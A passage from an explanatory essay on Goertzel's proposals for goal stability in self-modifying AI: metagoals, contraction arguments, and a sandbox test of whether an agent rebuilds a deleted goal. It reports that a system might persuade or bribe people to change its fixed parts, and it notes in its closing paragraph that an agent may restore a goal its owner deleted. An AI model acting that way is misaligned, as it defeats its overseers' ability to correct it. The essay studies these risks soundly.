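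Goertzel conjectured that such an agent would provably keep its architecture while pursuing its goal, as long as the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He began a proof but did not finish it. He called the Gödel machine infeasible and considered his own design more practical because it could use ordinary program-search methods. But much of the difficulty then lies in the evaluator. If circumstances change, something has to update the goal while preserving its intent, and if another evaluator does this, that evaluator needs a goal too.

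By 2024 Goertzel had rejected relying on parts that can't change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) argues that the adaptable parts of an advanced system would often find ways around the fixed ones, and that the system might also persuade or bribe somebody to change them. Goertzel proposes giving the agent metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. Some are meant to keep the top-level goals stable, and others to let them change at a moderate pace.

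One version relies on contraction, in which each step reduces the distance to a fixed point by at least a constant factor. For example, if each self-modification leaves the agent at most 0.8 times as far from its intended goals as before, ten modifications reduce an initial distance of 1 to at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Goertzel only sketches the proofs. Even with complete proofs, a designer would need a way to measure the distance between goals and evidence that real modifications reduce it.

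In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel extends this approach from an agent's deliberate changes to damage it does not choose. He calls a goal stored if a sentence states it, stable if the agent's deliberate changes do not drift away from it, and possessed if the agent would rebuild it after losing it. To test for possession, a tester copies the agent into a sandbox, deletes the sentence that states the goal, and checks whether an equivalent goal returns and again controls the agent's behaviour. The tester can also delete related memories and measure how long recovery takes.

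Goertzel believes that most present AI systems would fail this test because their goal is just a line in a prompt. This oversimplifies language models, which often still follow a deleted rule because of their training, although a rule that persists in the weights has not been reconstructed. In OmegaClaw, an agent system he works with, memories and repair rules are meant to reconstruct the missing goal. He thinks OmegaClaw agents can possess goals and OpenClaw agents do so much less, but he has not yet published measurements.

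He recommends combining repair with a checkpoint that reviews deliberate changes. A checkpoint can't stop gradual damage from forgetting or corruption, while repair may not cope with one large change that somebody approved. Suppose that each round of changes and damage moves an agent 1 unit away from its goal, and repair then halves the total distance. Starting from 0, the distance after repair is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and stays below 1. Without repair, the distance reaches 100 after 100 rounds, though each step is small. Approval of a new change should therefore depend on how well the agent has recovered from earlier ones.

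If an agent can reconstruct a deleted goal from its memories, the goal is harder for both an attacker and the agent's owner to remove. An owner might delete a wrong goal from the file, only for the agent to restore it. To prevent this, the owner would also have to find and change those memories, or disable the repair process until the new goal was established.
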